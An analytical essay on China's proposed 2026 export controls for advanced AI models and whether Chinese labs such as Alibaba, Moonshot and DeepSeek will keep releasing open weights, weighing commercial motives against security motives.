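In summer 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, according to a Reuters report relayed by Transpacifica. In October, the ministry proposed new export controls on 23 AI-related technologies. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) explains that the draft thresholds include 10²⁶ training operations, two trillion parameters and a global top-ten ranking on relevant leaderboards. The public had until 15 November to comment.

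If passing any one of these thresholds is enough, Moonshot would need permission to release a model the size of Kimi K3 to foreigners. DeepSeek-V3 would be far below the limits, at a third of the one for parameters and about a thirtieth of the one for computing power. But foreigners most want the labs' newest models, and some of those exceed at least one limit.

The draft doesn't cover access through APIs and websites, so a Chinese lab could keep selling foreigners access to its best model but might not be allowed to release its weights to them. That would be a step towards the state-led closure that Dafoe described in 2018. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke thinks Beijing isn't stopping the flow of models now but is making clear that it can.

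The government also has a security argument. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Tencent weakened the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

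Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November, the day after the consultation closed, and withheld the weights. The draft rules may have been the reason, since the model's 2.4 trillion parameters exceed the proposed limit, but Alibaba had kept flagship models closed before anyone proposed the rules. Jordamøn traces the closures to Alibaba's target of $100 billion in yearly cloud revenue within five years. Alibaba had also published no technical report or model card, according to TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026), and concern about hackers hardly explains that omission.

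Alibaba's case weakens the argument that a company behind the leading labs should give its models away if it has a cloud business. Qwen's open weights brought developers to Alibaba's cloud, but they also let every other cloud company offer the same models, whereas customers for a closed model would have to go to Alibaba. Once Qwen was famous, Alibaba probably lost more business to other cloud companies than it gained from further publicity.

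### Would a leading Chinese lab stay open?

Several writers thought Chinese openness might end. The Diplomat suggested in 2024 that Beijing's attitude could change if a Chinese model took first place, and Yoon thought Chinese firms might eventually restrict access to protect their revenue. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) described a longer pattern in which China's leaders encourage technology companies when they feel behind and tighten control when they feel strong. By 2025, they noted, the leaders felt confident about AI but worried about the economy, so the pattern no longer clearly predicted what they would do.

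The export proposal fits this pattern well, since it came three months after Kimi K3 topped the leaderboard. The evidence from the labs themselves is more mixed. Moonshot gave away a model that was briefly the best in the world at one kind of task. Alibaba closed Qwen4-Max even though, by its own account, the model ranked only sixth on Code Arena, another coding leaderboard. So whether a lab closes a model seems to depend less on taking the lead than on having a good way to charge for the model, as it did at Meta.

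No Chinese lab has yet held a clear lead across most tasks for several months, so nobody knows what a lab with such a lead would do. The export rules could also make its choice hard to interpret, because a lab that obeys them would withhold the weights of its best model whatever it wanted. Decisions the rules leave to the labs will be more informative. If a lab withholds a model that is well below the rules' thresholds, it probably has commercial reasons. A growing delay between selling a model and releasing its weights would also suggest commercial reasons.

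DeepSeek's future papers may be the best evidence of why it publishes, provided the final rules don't restrict them. If DeepSeek has to keep its next weights in China but still explains how it trained them, that will show Liang meant what he said in 2024. If the papers get shorter after DeepSeek goes public, the simpler explanation will be that it could afford openness while his hedge fund was paying for it.
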